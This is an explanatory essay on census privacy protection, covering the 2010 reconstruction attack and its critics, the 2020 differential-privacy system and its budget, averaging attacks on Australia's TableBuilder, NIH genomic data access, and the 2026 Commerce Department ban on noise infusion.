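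They also pointed to a test in which the Bureau swapped half of all households into different blocks and repeated the attack. The match rate fell only from 44.6 to 42.7 per cent. The Bureau concluded that even extreme swapping doesn't stop reconstruction. Ruggles and Van Riper drew the more natural conclusion that most of the matches had been due to chance.

Abowd and colleagues reply that the simulation counted matches too generously. If a block has one woman aged 30, five guesses of "a woman aged 30" would all count as correct. In the Bureau's procedure, each resident can match only one record. The criticism is fair, and a stricter count would lower the score for guessing, but it doesn't explain the result of the swapping test.

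In blocks with fewer than ten residents, however, random guesses found the right age and sex only 2.6 per cent of the time, whereas the Bureau matched just over 20 per cent of people on age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper explain the 20 per cent by the tables' five-year age groups, within which a random guess at the exact age would be right about one time in five. But that explanation works only if the attacker already has everything else right. They agree that anyone can rearrange the block tables into individual records with "near-perfect accuracy", apart from exact age, but disagree with the Bureau about whether this matters.

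Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, tested simple guessing on 2010 tables that the Bureau had reissued with the kind of noise it planned for 2020, so that users could judge their quality. Francis looked up the most common race and ethnicity in each block and assumed that every adult there shared it. This was right 75 per cent of the time, the same as the Bureau's attack with census-quality names. The guesses covered 98 per cent of people, compared with 85 per cent for the Bureau's attack, and required only an address, while the Bureau's attacker also needed each person's age and sex. The Bureau intends people to draw conclusions like this from its tables, so Francis calls the method a "non-attack" and argues that the Bureau had measured privacy wrongly.

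Abowd and colleagues concede that guessing the majority does as well overall as the reconstruction. But that guess is wrong for all 3.4 million people who differ from their block's majority, and the reconstruction makes the most difference for them. This is a good answer to Francis, although the Bureau could give it only after changing what it measured. Its headline figures in 2021 were averages over the whole population, and the critics were right that those averages were weak evidence of whether anyone's answers had leaked.

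### What if many reconstructions fit?

Muralidhar, of the University of Oklahoma, argues that an attacker can't trust one reconstruction when so many others fit the same tables. The Wyoming tract that includes the block of thirteen men also happens to have thirteen non-Hispanic Black men aged 25 to 29, spread over nine blocks. The tract tables show that one is 25, seven are 26, two are 27, two are 28 and one is 29. The block tables give only the age group, so they don't reveal who has which age. The number of ways to share out the ages is

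13! / (1! × 7! × 2! × 2! × 1!) = 308,880.

Muralidhar made ten reconstructions of all 338 men in that age group in the tract and matched each one to the same made-up list of names. Each match looked successful by itself because it attached names to between 76 and 81 per cent of the records. But on average, two reconstructions gave the same name to only 16 per cent of the records, and no record received the same name in more than eight of the ten reconstructions.

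This is a serious problem for the procedure that the Bureau described in 2021, which matched people by exact age and then allowed a difference of one year. It is less of a problem for the later results. Muralidhar's ten reconstructions differ only in the exact ages they assign within the age group, so they all have the same number of men of each race and ethnicity in each block. If a block has only one man aged 25 to 29, an attacker can find him by his age group and gets the same race and ethnicity from every reconstruction. The objection still holds where several men in a block share an age group but not a race, because exact ages matter there.

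Muralidhar and the computer scientist Josep Domingo-Ferrer continued the argument in a 2023 paper, *Database reconstruction is not so easy and is different from reidentification*. Abowd and colleagues say that such criticisms rely on incomplete versions of the problem. Their main evidence is solution variability, because it measures how different the possible solutions can be rather than how many there are. A block can have thousands of possible solutions by exact age but only one by age group.

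### Ranking the records by confidence

An attacker might also be able to pick out reliable records when many reconstructions fit the published tables. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts with a random set of records and repeatedly adjusts it until its totals are close to the published ones. The method does this many times from different starting points, then ranks each type of record by how often it turns up.

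They reason that the real data is one of the many datasets that could have produced the tables. If each run picked one of these datasets at random, according to how plausible it was, a record that appeared in 90 per cent of runs would have a 90 per cent chance of being in the real data. The actual program only approximates this, so the team tested it on synthetic census records that the Bureau had released. Nearly all of the highest-ranked records were in the data. Even from a random start, the method found more correct records than guesses based on the make-up of the nation, state, county or tract. Only guesses based on the block itself did better, and the method improved on those when it started from them. The experiment ran on an ordinary desktop computer.

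In *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and counted how many people shared each record. The most common records ranked highest. In the block tests, about 800 people shared the most common record, so finding it wouldn't help anyone single out an individual. Records belonging to just one person ranked low, where false records vastly outnumbered them. Depending on the test, the runs produced between four and 48 false types of record for every type in the real data.

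In a published reply, which Sánchez and colleagues quote, Dick's team argued that having the same record as someone else doesn't protect a person. Suppose a survey has identical records for two married 46-year-old men, including their race, education and income. An attacker who reconstructs that record learns both men's incomes without having to tell them apart. Sánchez and colleagues answer that this works only if nobody else in the data fits the same description but has a different income, and if the reconstruction doesn't contain made-up people like that.

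Both sides are partly right, but leave-one-out reasoning supports Sánchez and colleagues on the records at the top of the list. If one person out of 800 had stayed out of the census, an attacker would have drawn the same conclusion about that person. The two married men are more exposed, because each man's record is half of the evidence about the other. The ranking therefore reliably identifies records that are in the data, but not which people are at risk. The tests were also a poor guide to the risk in small places. Dick and colleagues deliberately included the largest block in each state, while solution variability shows that small blocks are the most exposed.

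### What could an outsider do with the records?

Ruggles and Van Riper argue that no attacker would spend the time and money to reconstruct census records, because the census asks only for a few basic facts, many of which are available from voter registers or property records. Their point about time and money is weaker now, because the Bureau approved the release of its reconstructed file in 2022, and the study's public archive includes the programs and data needed to rebuild all 308.7 million records.

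Abowd and colleagues suggest that the most likely users would be people like consultants who redraw electoral districts and demographers who work for local governments. They already keep lists of names and addresses, and they have good reasons to want better information about race and ethnicity. Children are a more worrying case, because legal restrictions often keep their details out of commercial databases, while the census counts them in every block.

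The team also worry about more sensitive facts, such as which households include same-sex couples or adopted children, or have more tenants than the law allows. Their attack didn't reconstruct households. They explain how to use additional published tables to add each person's relationship to the householder, but they didn't try this, so the study doesn't show how accurate the results would be.

An outsider in 2010 would also have done worse than the 95 per cent figure implies. When the team used the commercial list to study people who differed from their neighbours, they kept only the 106 million entries they knew had the right person in the right block. An outsider would have had all 287 million usable entries and couldn't have told which addresses were correct. The team also used people's true census answers to decide who differed from the majority, but an attacker would have had to use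 the reconstruction, which swapping had altered in places. By 2020, the available commercial and government data was much more accurate, which makes the attack more dangerous.

An attacker would normally need to check a sample of the inferences, perhaps with a small survey, to learn how reliable they are. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that their paper now provides some of that information. The paper also shows that about 96 per cent of the records in the swapped file match the original, although the Bureau has never published its swapping rate.

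The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the 2010 tables revealed the race and ethnicity of some people who stood out from their neighbours, but much weaker evidence that outsiders could have exploited this on a large scale. How much this matters depends partly on the law. Title 13 protects even answers that aren't sensitive, and it makes no exception for facts available elsewhere.

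## What protections were available afterwards, and what did each cost?

In 2017 the Census Bureau decided that its older methods would not protect the 2020 census against known attacks, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). It could leave out more numbers, swap more households, or add noise under differential privacy. All three make tables less useful, but the Bureau had to keep them usable for redistricting, because states redraw their voting districts after every census and build them out of census blocks.

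Abowd and colleagues compared these options in the same study that attacked the 2010 tables. To test swapping and the noise-based system used in 2020, they applied each to the original 2010 records and reran the whole attack. The middle columns below cover the 3.4 million most exposed people, who were alone in their sex and age group and differed from their block's majority. The attacker has the census-quality list of names.

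| Protection | Rebuilt records that match the original | Race and ethnicity inferred correctly, when the attack found a match | People correctly inferred | Accuracy of the tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as done in 2010 | 91.9% | 95% | 2.30 million | The published standard |
| 5% of homes swapped | 91.1% | 97% | 3.11 million | Similar to 2010 |
| 50% of homes swapped | 62.6% | 78% | 1.57 million | Far worse than the 2020 system on most statistics |
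| 2020 system | 36.6% | 22% | 147,000 | Met the Bureau's redistricting target |

### Hiding cells or swapping more homes

An agency that suppresses risky cells must also hide some harmless ones, because a reader can work out a single missing cell by subtraction. Statisticians call this second step complementary suppression. Abowd and colleagues applied the 1980 census rules, which lacked it, to the four tables on race and ethnicity that states use for redistricting. The rules would have blanked up to 83.8 per cent of the cells and removed up to 87.7 per cent of the block-level tables. No state could have drawn districts from what was left, and the hidden cells would still have had no provable protection. The Bureau knew about the redistricting problem in 1980, and that problem was one of the main reasons it moved to swapping in 1990.

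Swapping 5 per cent of homes kept the tables accurate but protected the most exposed people even less than the 2010 method had. Unlike the 2010 method, the experimental version did not give priority to homes in thinly populated blocks. Swapping half of all homes ruined the tables' accuracy, and the attacker was still right about three times in four, because every household that was not swapped kept its true answers in the right block.

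The team tried only two swapping rates and did not target the people most at risk with either, so a better-designed swap might work better than both. But a 2022 study by Christ, Radway and Bellovin, which Abowd and colleagues cite, also supports the Bureau staff's conclusion. It found that differential privacy could work as well as swapping for redistricting and protect people better.

Against the 2020 system, the attacker did hardly better than by guessing in proportion to the block's make-up, which would be right 20 per cent of the time. The result was the same whether the attacker rebuilt records from the tables or had the protected records. That removes the contradiction in the 2010 rules, which had protected records much more strictly than tables. However, the test covers only one attack, and the Bureau designed both the attack and the defence.

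### From the nation down to the block

*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Bureau protected the redistricting file. The file sorts residents into 2,016 types by voting age, Hispanic ethnicity, 63 combinations of race, and whether they live in a household or in one of seven kinds of group quarters, such as prisons and student housing.

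The system counts the residents of each type in the nation and in every state, county, tract, block group and block, along with broader categories such as all adults. It then adds random noise to nearly every count. Each person is counted at all six levels, so the Bureau has to divide one privacy budget among the levels and then among the groups of counts within each level.

In the noisy counts, counties don't add up to their state, and some counts are below zero. To correct this, the system first finds the national table, with no negative numbers, that best fits the noisy national counts. It rounds that table to whole numbers and doesn't change it again. Next it fits the states, which must add up to the national table, then the counties within each state, and so on down to the blocks. Finally, it writes one artificial record for each person, because the Bureau's existing software could make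 tables only from records.

Three kinds of figure get no noise:

- the total population of each state, because the Constitution requires the House of Representatives to share out its seats by an actual count
- the number of housing units in each block
- the number and type of occupied group quarters in each block.

The Bureau already shared housing and group-quarters counts with local governments to keep its address list up to date. Publishing an exact figure amounts to an infinite privacy loss for that figure, and the Bureau leaves these losses out of its accounting. It also published fewer exact figures in 2020 than it had before. Swapping in 2010 never changed a block's population, but in 2020 every population count below the state level became inexact.

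### How empty blocks gained residents

The noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, but removing the negative numbers creates a bias. Suppose two blocks have exactly 20 residents between them, all in the second block, and the noise moves the first block's count up or down by three with equal probability. If it goes up, the system publishes 3 and 17. If it goes down, the system can't publish −3, so it publishes 0 and 20. On average, the empty block gains 1.5 people and the other loses 1.5.

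The same thing happened on a large scale when the Bureau ran the final system on the 2010 census. In 191,175 blocks that had housing but no residents, it added an average of 2.7 imaginary people per block. It also tended to count slightly too many people in blocks with few residents and slightly too few in populous ones. Abowd and colleagues call controlling these errors the hardest part of building the system. They attribute the errors entirely to the requirement to produce records, not to differential privacy. Publishing the noisy counts unchanged would avoid the bias, but the tables would include negative numbers of people.

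The system handles people and housing separately, so dividing a small area's household population by its number of occupied homes gives an unreliable average household size.

### Setting the budget by trial

The Bureau tuned the system on the 2010 census, because settings chosen using the 2020 answers would reveal something about those answers. Between October 2019 and April 2021, it released five rounds of demonstration files, which were 2010 data run through the latest version of the system. Users could compare these files with the 2010 tables they already knew.

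The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* describes significant distortions in the test files, both in small areas and in figures on race and ethnicity. In *New DAS Phase*, the U.S. Census Bureau acknowledged that many users still found the errors in the November 2020 files unacceptably high. It attributed the errors to the low privacy-loss budget it had set for all the test files.

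Staff then spent about five months looking for the smallest budget that would meet a target for redistricting. In at least 95 per cent of areas with 500 or more people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to be within five percentage points of its share in the census. Some of these tests compared results with the published 2010 figures, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* points out that those figures already contained errors from swapping.

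The Bureau released the April 2021 files with both the old budget and the new one, so users could separate the effect of a better algorithm from the effect of a bigger budget. Users had about a month to respond, according to the timetable in the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). The Bureau made its final decision on 9 June, and its *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021) lists the changes. Users had found that figures for tribal lands had become less accurate, and that errors differed between diverse and homogeneous areas. They also wanted better figures for towns, race and ethnicity, and the share of homes that were occupied. The Bureau adjusted the algorithm and raised the budget again. It refused a request for nearly perfect block counts, which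 would have left no working protection.

The Bureau measured privacy loss in ρ (rho), a unit suited to noise drawn from a bell curve. Like ε, ρ adds up across releases. For the counts in this file, the variance of the noise is 1/ρ, so a ρ of 0.25 means a standard deviation of two people. The table shows the budget for data about people and the average error in total population when the Bureau ran the final settings on 2010 data.

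| Level | ρ, April 2021 | ρ, final | Average error (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 |
| State | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0 |
| County | 0.08 | 0.28 | 1.8 |
| Tract | 0.05 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| Block group | 0.18 | 0.78 | 16.0 |
| Block | 0.53 | 0.10 | 4.9 |
| All levels | 1.05 | 2.56 | |

Most of the state share goes to measuring how each state's population divides between tribal lands and everywhere else. The error for block groups is large because the system regroups blocks to fit the boundaries of towns and tribal lands, so the official block groups have to be pieced together from smaller noisy areas.

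Housing data had a further ρ of 0.07, for a total of 2.63. In the more familiar unit, the Bureau announced an ε of 19.61, of which 17.14 was for people, up from 12.2 in April. In a near-worst case, an ε of 17.14 allows some results to become about 28 million times as likely because of one person's record, with a chance of at most one in ten billion that this limit fails. Accepting a larger chance of failure gives a smaller ε for the same noise.

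The total also doesn't show how the Bureau divided the budget. While the overall ρ more than doubled, the amount for blocks fell by four fifths, so it became harder to learn which block someone lived in. Most of the block budget went to the 2,016 detailed counts, giving each one noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2. One Asian resident changes a block's count by one, which noise of that size easily hides. Even so, the formal guarantee is loose at these settings. The failed attack is better evidence that the 2020 system protects people, though differential privacy's main attraction was that it should also limit attacks nobody had tried.

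With the final settings, the system met the redistricting target even in towns with only 200 to 249 people. Increasing the budget by 10 per cent cut the average errors by only about 3 per cent. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, a Bureau working group compared ten methods for 2030 and again chose this kind of noise for block populations. A notice on that page now says the plan is out of date because of the Commerce Department's ban.

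### Australia's noise was too weak

The US Census Bureau could plan its noise around a fixed list of tables. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) can't know in advance how many counts people will request, because its TableBuilder website lets them design their own tables from the Australian census. TableBuilder adds a small random number, within a fixed range, to each count and hides very low counts. It always adds the same number to counts of the same set of people, to stop users from repeating a question and averaging the answers.

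*Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) shows a way around this. Suppose an attacker wants to know exactly how many people in a region are aged 17 to 28. The attacker splits the twelve ages into two groups, asks for the number of people in each, and adds the answers. A different split gives the same true total, but the groups contain different people, so the noise is new. There are 2,047 ways to split twelve ages in two, so the attacker can collect many sums and average them. If the noise is a random whole number from −2 to 2, each sum is typically off by about two, but the average of 200 sums is typically off by 0.14, so rounding it gives the exact total.

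The attacker can also uncover a count that the website hides, such as the number of people aged 97. The attacker averages once for a larger group that includes the 97-year-olds and once for the same group without them, then subtracts the second average from the first.

For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar tested an interface to the same algorithm instead of attacking the real census. They used synthetic data with 107 categories and noise of up to two. With 200 splits for each category, they recovered all 107 counts, including six that the algorithm had hidden. Widening the noise only slowed them down. On a public extract of US census data, with noise of up to five, they recovered 93 per cent of the counts by age with 250 splits.

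The ABS acknowledged the weakness and said it would limit the number of queries per user, monitor how people used the website, and give unregistered guests only coarser data. The limit would have to be very strict, since 100 queries for each category were enough to recover 97 per cent of the counts in the synthetic data. These measures were too weak because the noise stayed the same size however many queries people made. Asghar and Kaafar calculate that the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of queries, the rate that Dinur and Nissim's work had pointed to in 2003.

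### Exact data under supervision

Agencies can also leave the data exact and control who sees it. The Census Bureau and its partners run secure research data centres for this purpose. A researcher submits a proposal, passes a background check and swears to keep the data confidential, under the same penalties as the Bureau's own staff. The researcher works on the Bureau's systems and can take results away only after staff have reviewed them.

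Research centres place the burden on users. Approval can take months, and the Bureau accepts only projects that benefit its own programmes. Other people can't check the work without going through a similar process. When Abowd and colleagues published their attack, the journal's editor and referees needed a special policy to verify the calculations on confidential data. Research centres also can't replace public tables, because a state has to be able to show voters and courts the figures behind its districts. Anything a researcher publishes is another release from the same records, so it still needs protection.

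### The NIH's restriction was too broad

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) put previously public statistics under controlled access. Genetic studies often publish pooled figures, without individual records, showing how common each of many thousands of DNA variants is among their participants. But *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed how to tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a mixture, even if that person had contributed less than 0.1 per cent of it.

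The method compares the person's variants with how common those variants are in the mixture and in a reference group. Each variant only slightly shifts the odds that the person is in the mixture, but the shifts add up over thousands of variants. The same method works on a study's pooled figures, so someone who already had a person's genetic data could learn that the person had taken part in, for example, a study of a particular disease. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, responded by restricting access to such figures, according to *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*.

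Later work found the attack less reliable than it had seemed. Bruce Weir, in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*, describes an analysis by Braun and others showing that people's tendency to inherit neighbouring variants together could distort the result.

In November 2018 the NIH reopened the pooled figures from most of the studies it supports. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, wrote that the agency knew of nobody who had been matched to a study this way, except in research meant to show that it was possible. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an insurer or employer who matched someone would have no reason to disclose it. But journals had kept publishing the same kind of statistics throughout the restriction, and other groups had built popular public databases of them, so the restriction had inconvenienced researchers for ten years while leaving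 much of the risk in place.

It had also treated every study alike, although the danger was greatest in a few. The NIH now keeps controlled access for sensitive studies, such as those of isolated communities or stigmatised conditions. According to NIH's *Responsible Use of Human Genomic Data Informational Resource*, the institution that submits the data decides which studies are sensitive.

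## Why did the new protection start a political fight, and where does it stand?

The fight over the 2020 census mixed up three disputes: whether the attack on the 2010 tables had exposed a real danger, how much accuracy the Bureau should give up to prevent it, and who has the right to decide. These questions are separate, so someone could accept that the danger was real and still think the Bureau added too much noise, or reject the attack, dislike the noise, and still not want a cabinet secretary choosing statistical methods. In 2021 the argument was mostly about accuracy, but since the Commerce Department banned noise altogether in June 2026, it has also been about who decides.

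### Who lost accuracy?

Noise distorts the counts of small populations most, because an error of ten people matters far more in a count of 40 than in a count of 40,000. Researchers who calculate death rates noticed this early. If two of a county's 40 Black residents die, the group's death rate is 5 per cent, but if noise lowers the population count to 30, the calculated rate rises to 6.7 per cent. *How Differential Privacy Will Affect Our Understanding of Health Disparities in the United States* (Alexis Santos-Lozada, Jeffrey Howard and Ashton Verdery, 2020) recalculated county death rates with the Bureau's first test file and found the largest changes for minorities in small and rural counties. That file had a much smaller privacy-loss budget than the final census, and therefore more noise, so it overstates the eventual damage.

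Users also had to wait longer for the data. The Bureau published its main tables on age and household type in May 2023, nearly two years later in the decade than the equivalent 2010 tables, though the pandemic caused part of the delay.

### Could states still draw fair districts?

Redistricting caused the most political trouble. In *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting* (2021), Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the published 2010 figures with the Bureau's April 2021 test files. They found that the new system tended to undercount racially or politically mixed precincts. A likely reason is that the Bureau's accuracy target covered only the largest racial or ethnic group in each area. They also simulated district maps and concluded that maps drawn from the noisy data would probably violate the "one person, one vote" rule as courts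 now interpret it.

Courts apply that rule very strictly to congressional districts. In 2002 a federal court rejected Pennsylvania's congressional map because its largest and smallest districts differed by 19 people. For state legislatures, courts usually tolerate a gap of up to 10 per cent.

The Bureau's final error figures allow a rough estimate of how much the noise changes a district's total. A congressional district has about 761,000 residents, in roughly 190 tracts, and the average error for a tract was 1.9 people. If the errors are independent and the district follows tract boundaries, its total will typically be wrong by about 1.9 × √190, or 26 people. That is more than the gap that got the Pennsylvania map rejected, but it is only 0.003 per cent of the district. The error is proportionally larger for a town council ward. If a ward has 500 residents in ten blocks, with an average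 error of 4.9 people per block, its total will typically be off by about 15 people, or 3 per cent.

The noise therefore makes exact population equality between congressional districts meaningless, but it does not make the districts noticeably unequal. Even without the noise, census counts could not establish exact equality, because no census finds everyone. The Bureau estimated from a follow-up survey that the 2020 census missed a net 5.0 per cent of Hispanic residents and 3.3 per cent of Black residents.

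In *Census TopDown* (2021), Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion than Kenny's team. They ran the Bureau's algorithm on reconstructed data for Texas and found that mapmakers could still balance district populations tolerably well, and that lawyers could still detect racially polarised voting, in which racial groups consistently prefer different candidates. Many cases under the Voting Rights Act require evidence of such voting.

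Kenny and colleagues also raised an objection about privacy. They predicted individual voters' race from their surnames and the make-up of their neighbourhoods, and the predictions were about as good with the noisy figures as without them. Mark Bun, Damien Desfontaines, Cynthia Dwork and others used leave-one-out reasoning to reply, in *Statistical Inference Is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), that such predictions would work equally well on someone who never returned a form. The reply is right about privacy, but it doesn't address the finding about mixed precincts.

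After that finding, the Bureau raised its privacy-loss budget again, and most of Kenny's team later examined the result. Their *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (2024) found that the 2020 system was about as accurate as the swapping it replaced. The new system's errors were generally no greater than other census errors, though they could still be substantial in small places. This is the best evidence on the redistricting question because it compares the new method with the old one rather than with a perfect count, which doesn't exist. It also comes from researchers who had been among the system's leading critics.

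### Two lawsuits and a campaign

Alabama sued in March 2021, before the Bureau had settled on a privacy budget. The state argued that federal law entitled it to real population counts for redistricting, not deliberately altered ones. Abowd's court declaration describing the reconstruction attack came from this case. In June, three federal judges refused to block the system, and Alabama dropped the suit that September. States across the country then drew their districts from the noisy data, as Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* recounts.

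National conservative groups took up the cause. Project 2025, a programme the Heritage Foundation organised for the next Republican president, called for more political appointees at the Census Bureau and a census question about citizenship. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Russell Vought, now President Trump's budget director, campaigned against differential privacy itself.

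In 2025 America First Legal, a law group co-founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued to force the Bureau to issue new 2020 census results. Removing the noise couldn't have changed how many seats each state has in Congress, because the Bureau had added none to the state populations that determine those seats. A three-judge court ruled that the group had sued too late. According to Michigan Public, the group then refiled the case and is still challenging another statistical technique used in the 2020 census.

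Neither suit produced a ruling that differential privacy was unlawful. The Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, didn't need one.

### What the order forbids

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), known as Department Administrative Order 216-26, took effect on 4 June 2026. It applies to the Census Bureau and to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates the country's gross domestic product. The order ranks the methods they may use:

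- Coarsening is the preferred method for every product.
- Suppression is a last resort, for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would "substantially defeat the accuracy or usability" of a product.
- Noise infusion "shall not be used for any statistical product".

The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to some of a dataset's entries. It doesn't mention swapping or synthetic data (artificial records generated to resemble real ones), but the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, last revised on 17 August, counts both as noise.

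This interpretation extends the ban far beyond the 2020 system. It also covers swapping, which the Bureau had relied on since 1990. Researchers who dismissed the reconstruction attack as mostly guesswork were in effect defending tables that swapping had protected. In *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, tax-data specialists Johnson and Bowen write that the order moves the Bureau closer to its standards for the 1980 census, which it has since called insufficient. When the Bureau tested those standards, they blanked so many cells that no state could have drawn districts. The 2026 order puts coarsening ahead of blanking, so the outcome may differ. But the obvious ways to coarsen data for a census block, the smallest area the Bureau publishes, are to merge the block with its neighbours, round its counts or combine its racial groups, and mapmakers need the detail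 that each of these would remove.

The ban is oddly narrow, covering only what the Census Bureau and BEA themselves disseminate. A Bureau employee can still use noise in a journal article or working paper, with a disclaimer that the views are the author's own, and outside researchers can use it in reports based on work at the secure research data centres. The Bureau can also keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more when it makes new products from them.

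### The case for accuracy and trust

The department argues that noise made official statistics less accurate. Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion", even where the law didn't require it, had undermined confidence in the department's products. NPR asked for examples but got no reply, Michigan Public reports.

When the Census Bureau tested the 2020 system on 2010 data, the system put imaginary residents in empty blocks. A local official who knows that nobody lives on a block has some reason to distrust a table that shows people there. Coarsening is easier to explain than noise. If a table lists a town as having between 50 and 100 residents over 85, that range is correct according to the census records, and readers can see how much detail is missing. With noise, they need to understand probability to know how far to trust a number.

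BEA offers some practical support. It had researched noise and was "poised to go that route" when the order arrived. It switched to grouping and rounding, and says this lets it publish more data while protecting the companies it surveys. That is plausible if the alternative is a blank cell, since a range gives readers more information. But BEA's experience with business surveys is a poor guide to the census, which has to describe millions of small blocks with figures that users can add together.

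### The case that the public gets less of both

Critics reply that the order doesn't even guarantee accuracy. The Association of Public Data Users argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that modern methods often give more accurate data than rounding. Suppose 50 blocks have four Asian residents each, or 200 in all. If the Bureau rounds every count to the nearest ten, it publishes zero for each block, and a mapmaker who adds up the blocks finds no Asian residents. If it instead adds noise with a standard deviation of two, most of the block counts will be wrong, but their sum will typically be within about 14 of 200. The Bureau could also publish a rounded total for the whole area, but only if it knew in advance which blocks the mapmaker would choose.

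Abowd, who led the Bureau's move to differential privacy and so has a reputation at stake, told NPR that coarsening is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically". He expects most political mapmakers to find the resulting data unusable. APDU points out that 33 rural counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents, so even county figures may be hard to publish there. School planners, who need to know how many children there are of each age, may get only five-year or ten-year age groups.

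In August, Bureau officials conceded that the order would make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. One employee told NPR anonymously that it wouldn't be a major overreaction to call the order "cataclysmic".

The Bureau may instead keep publishing as much as before with weaker protection. Dinur and Nissim's theorem shows that rounding doesn't stop an attacker who has enough rounded counts, so coarsening works only if the Bureau also limits how many tables it publishes and how finely they divide the population. The order sets no such limit. Beth Jarosz, APDU's vice president, told NPR that if the agencies keep publishing the same amount without their old tools, "privacy could potentially be at risk".

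APDU says that even critics of the 2020 system have expressed deep concerns about the order. IPUMS, a data archive at the University of Minnesota, signed a letter protesting one of the order's effects, the delay to the Bureau's largest annual survey. The archive was founded by Steven Ruggles, one of the most persistent critics of the reconstruction experiment. Its signature isn't a personal statement by Ruggles, but the archive's position is consistent with his criticism, since researchers who thought the Bureau gave up too much detail in 2020 have little reason to welcome a ban that may remove more.

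The order might also affect what the census asks. APDU says it is being used to justify removing some demographic information from the ten-year census. Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families gives a similar warning in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). Removing a question protects the answers, but it goes further than coarsening or suppression because nobody, including the government, would then have the information.

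### What has happened to the data?

The order gave no timetable and few practical details. North Carolina's state budget office, NC OSBM (2026), noted that the order left most implementation decisions for later. The Census Bureau provided some of the missing details in August.

| Product | What the Bureau plans |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | A demonstration file in mid-2027, for public comment |
| American Community Survey | A gradual change of methods, complete by 2029 |
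| County Business Patterns, on local employers | A search for alternatives to noise |
| Quarterly Financial Report, on company finances | A return to suppression |
| Most other economic indicators | No change, because they already use suppression |
| Job statistics made from state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues where agreements with states require it, until the parties update them |
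| Anything already published, including the 2020 census | No change |

The first visible disruption was to the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households about more than 40 topics, including income, education and housing costs. It is the only source of local figures for most of those topics. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no release date for the survey's one-year estimates for 2025 because it was still looking for a way to publish them that complied with the order. It released the equivalent figures in early September in each of the previous three years.

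A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to protest. The signatories included home builders, paediatricians and county governments as well as statisticians. Many users expected the delayed tables to be less detailed. In *ACS Data Delay* (2026), a thread Jarosz began on a forum for users of the survey, Mark Mather of the Population Reference Bureau wrote in September that some loss of detail seemed unavoidable.

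The Bureau released the estimates on 29 October. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of the new tables, chosen because they had small cells, with those from the previous four years. It found no conclusive evidence that the Bureau had cut anything systematically.

This is weak evidence against the gloomiest predictions. The one-year estimates cover only places with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for a few supplementary tables, and the critics were mainly worried about much smaller places. The survey's move to the new methods will also take until 2029, and the Bureau can meanwhile build tables from files that already contain noise. A reader can't tell from unchanged tables whether the old protection is still in place, the Bureau has found a good replacement, or it is now accepting more risk.

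The five-year estimates will be a harder test, because they pool enough answers to describe individual neighbourhoods. Census State Data Centers (2026) reported that in mid-October the Bureau's schedule still had no date for these estimates or for the survey's public sample of individual records. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was aiming to release the five-year estimates in January 2027.

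### Who may decide?

How much accuracy to give up for privacy is a policy choice, and the inventors of differential privacy accept this. So it isn't obviously improper for a cabinet secretary to want more accurate figures than the Bureau's staff would choose. The Data Foundation, a Washington group that promotes the use of data in government, separates that decision from the choice of technique: "Policy sets the direction; the methods determine what is actually achievable."

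The order favors accuracy and also bans noise, and the ban is harder to defend. Lutnick could have set a stricter accuracy target and left the statisticians to meet it. Under differential privacy, the Bureau can make its figures as accurate as anyone likes by increasing the privacy-loss budget, as it did in June 2021, so a preference for accuracy doesn't require a ban on noise. It might justify one if noise had damaged public trust so badly that no setting could repair it, but the department has produced no evidence of that.

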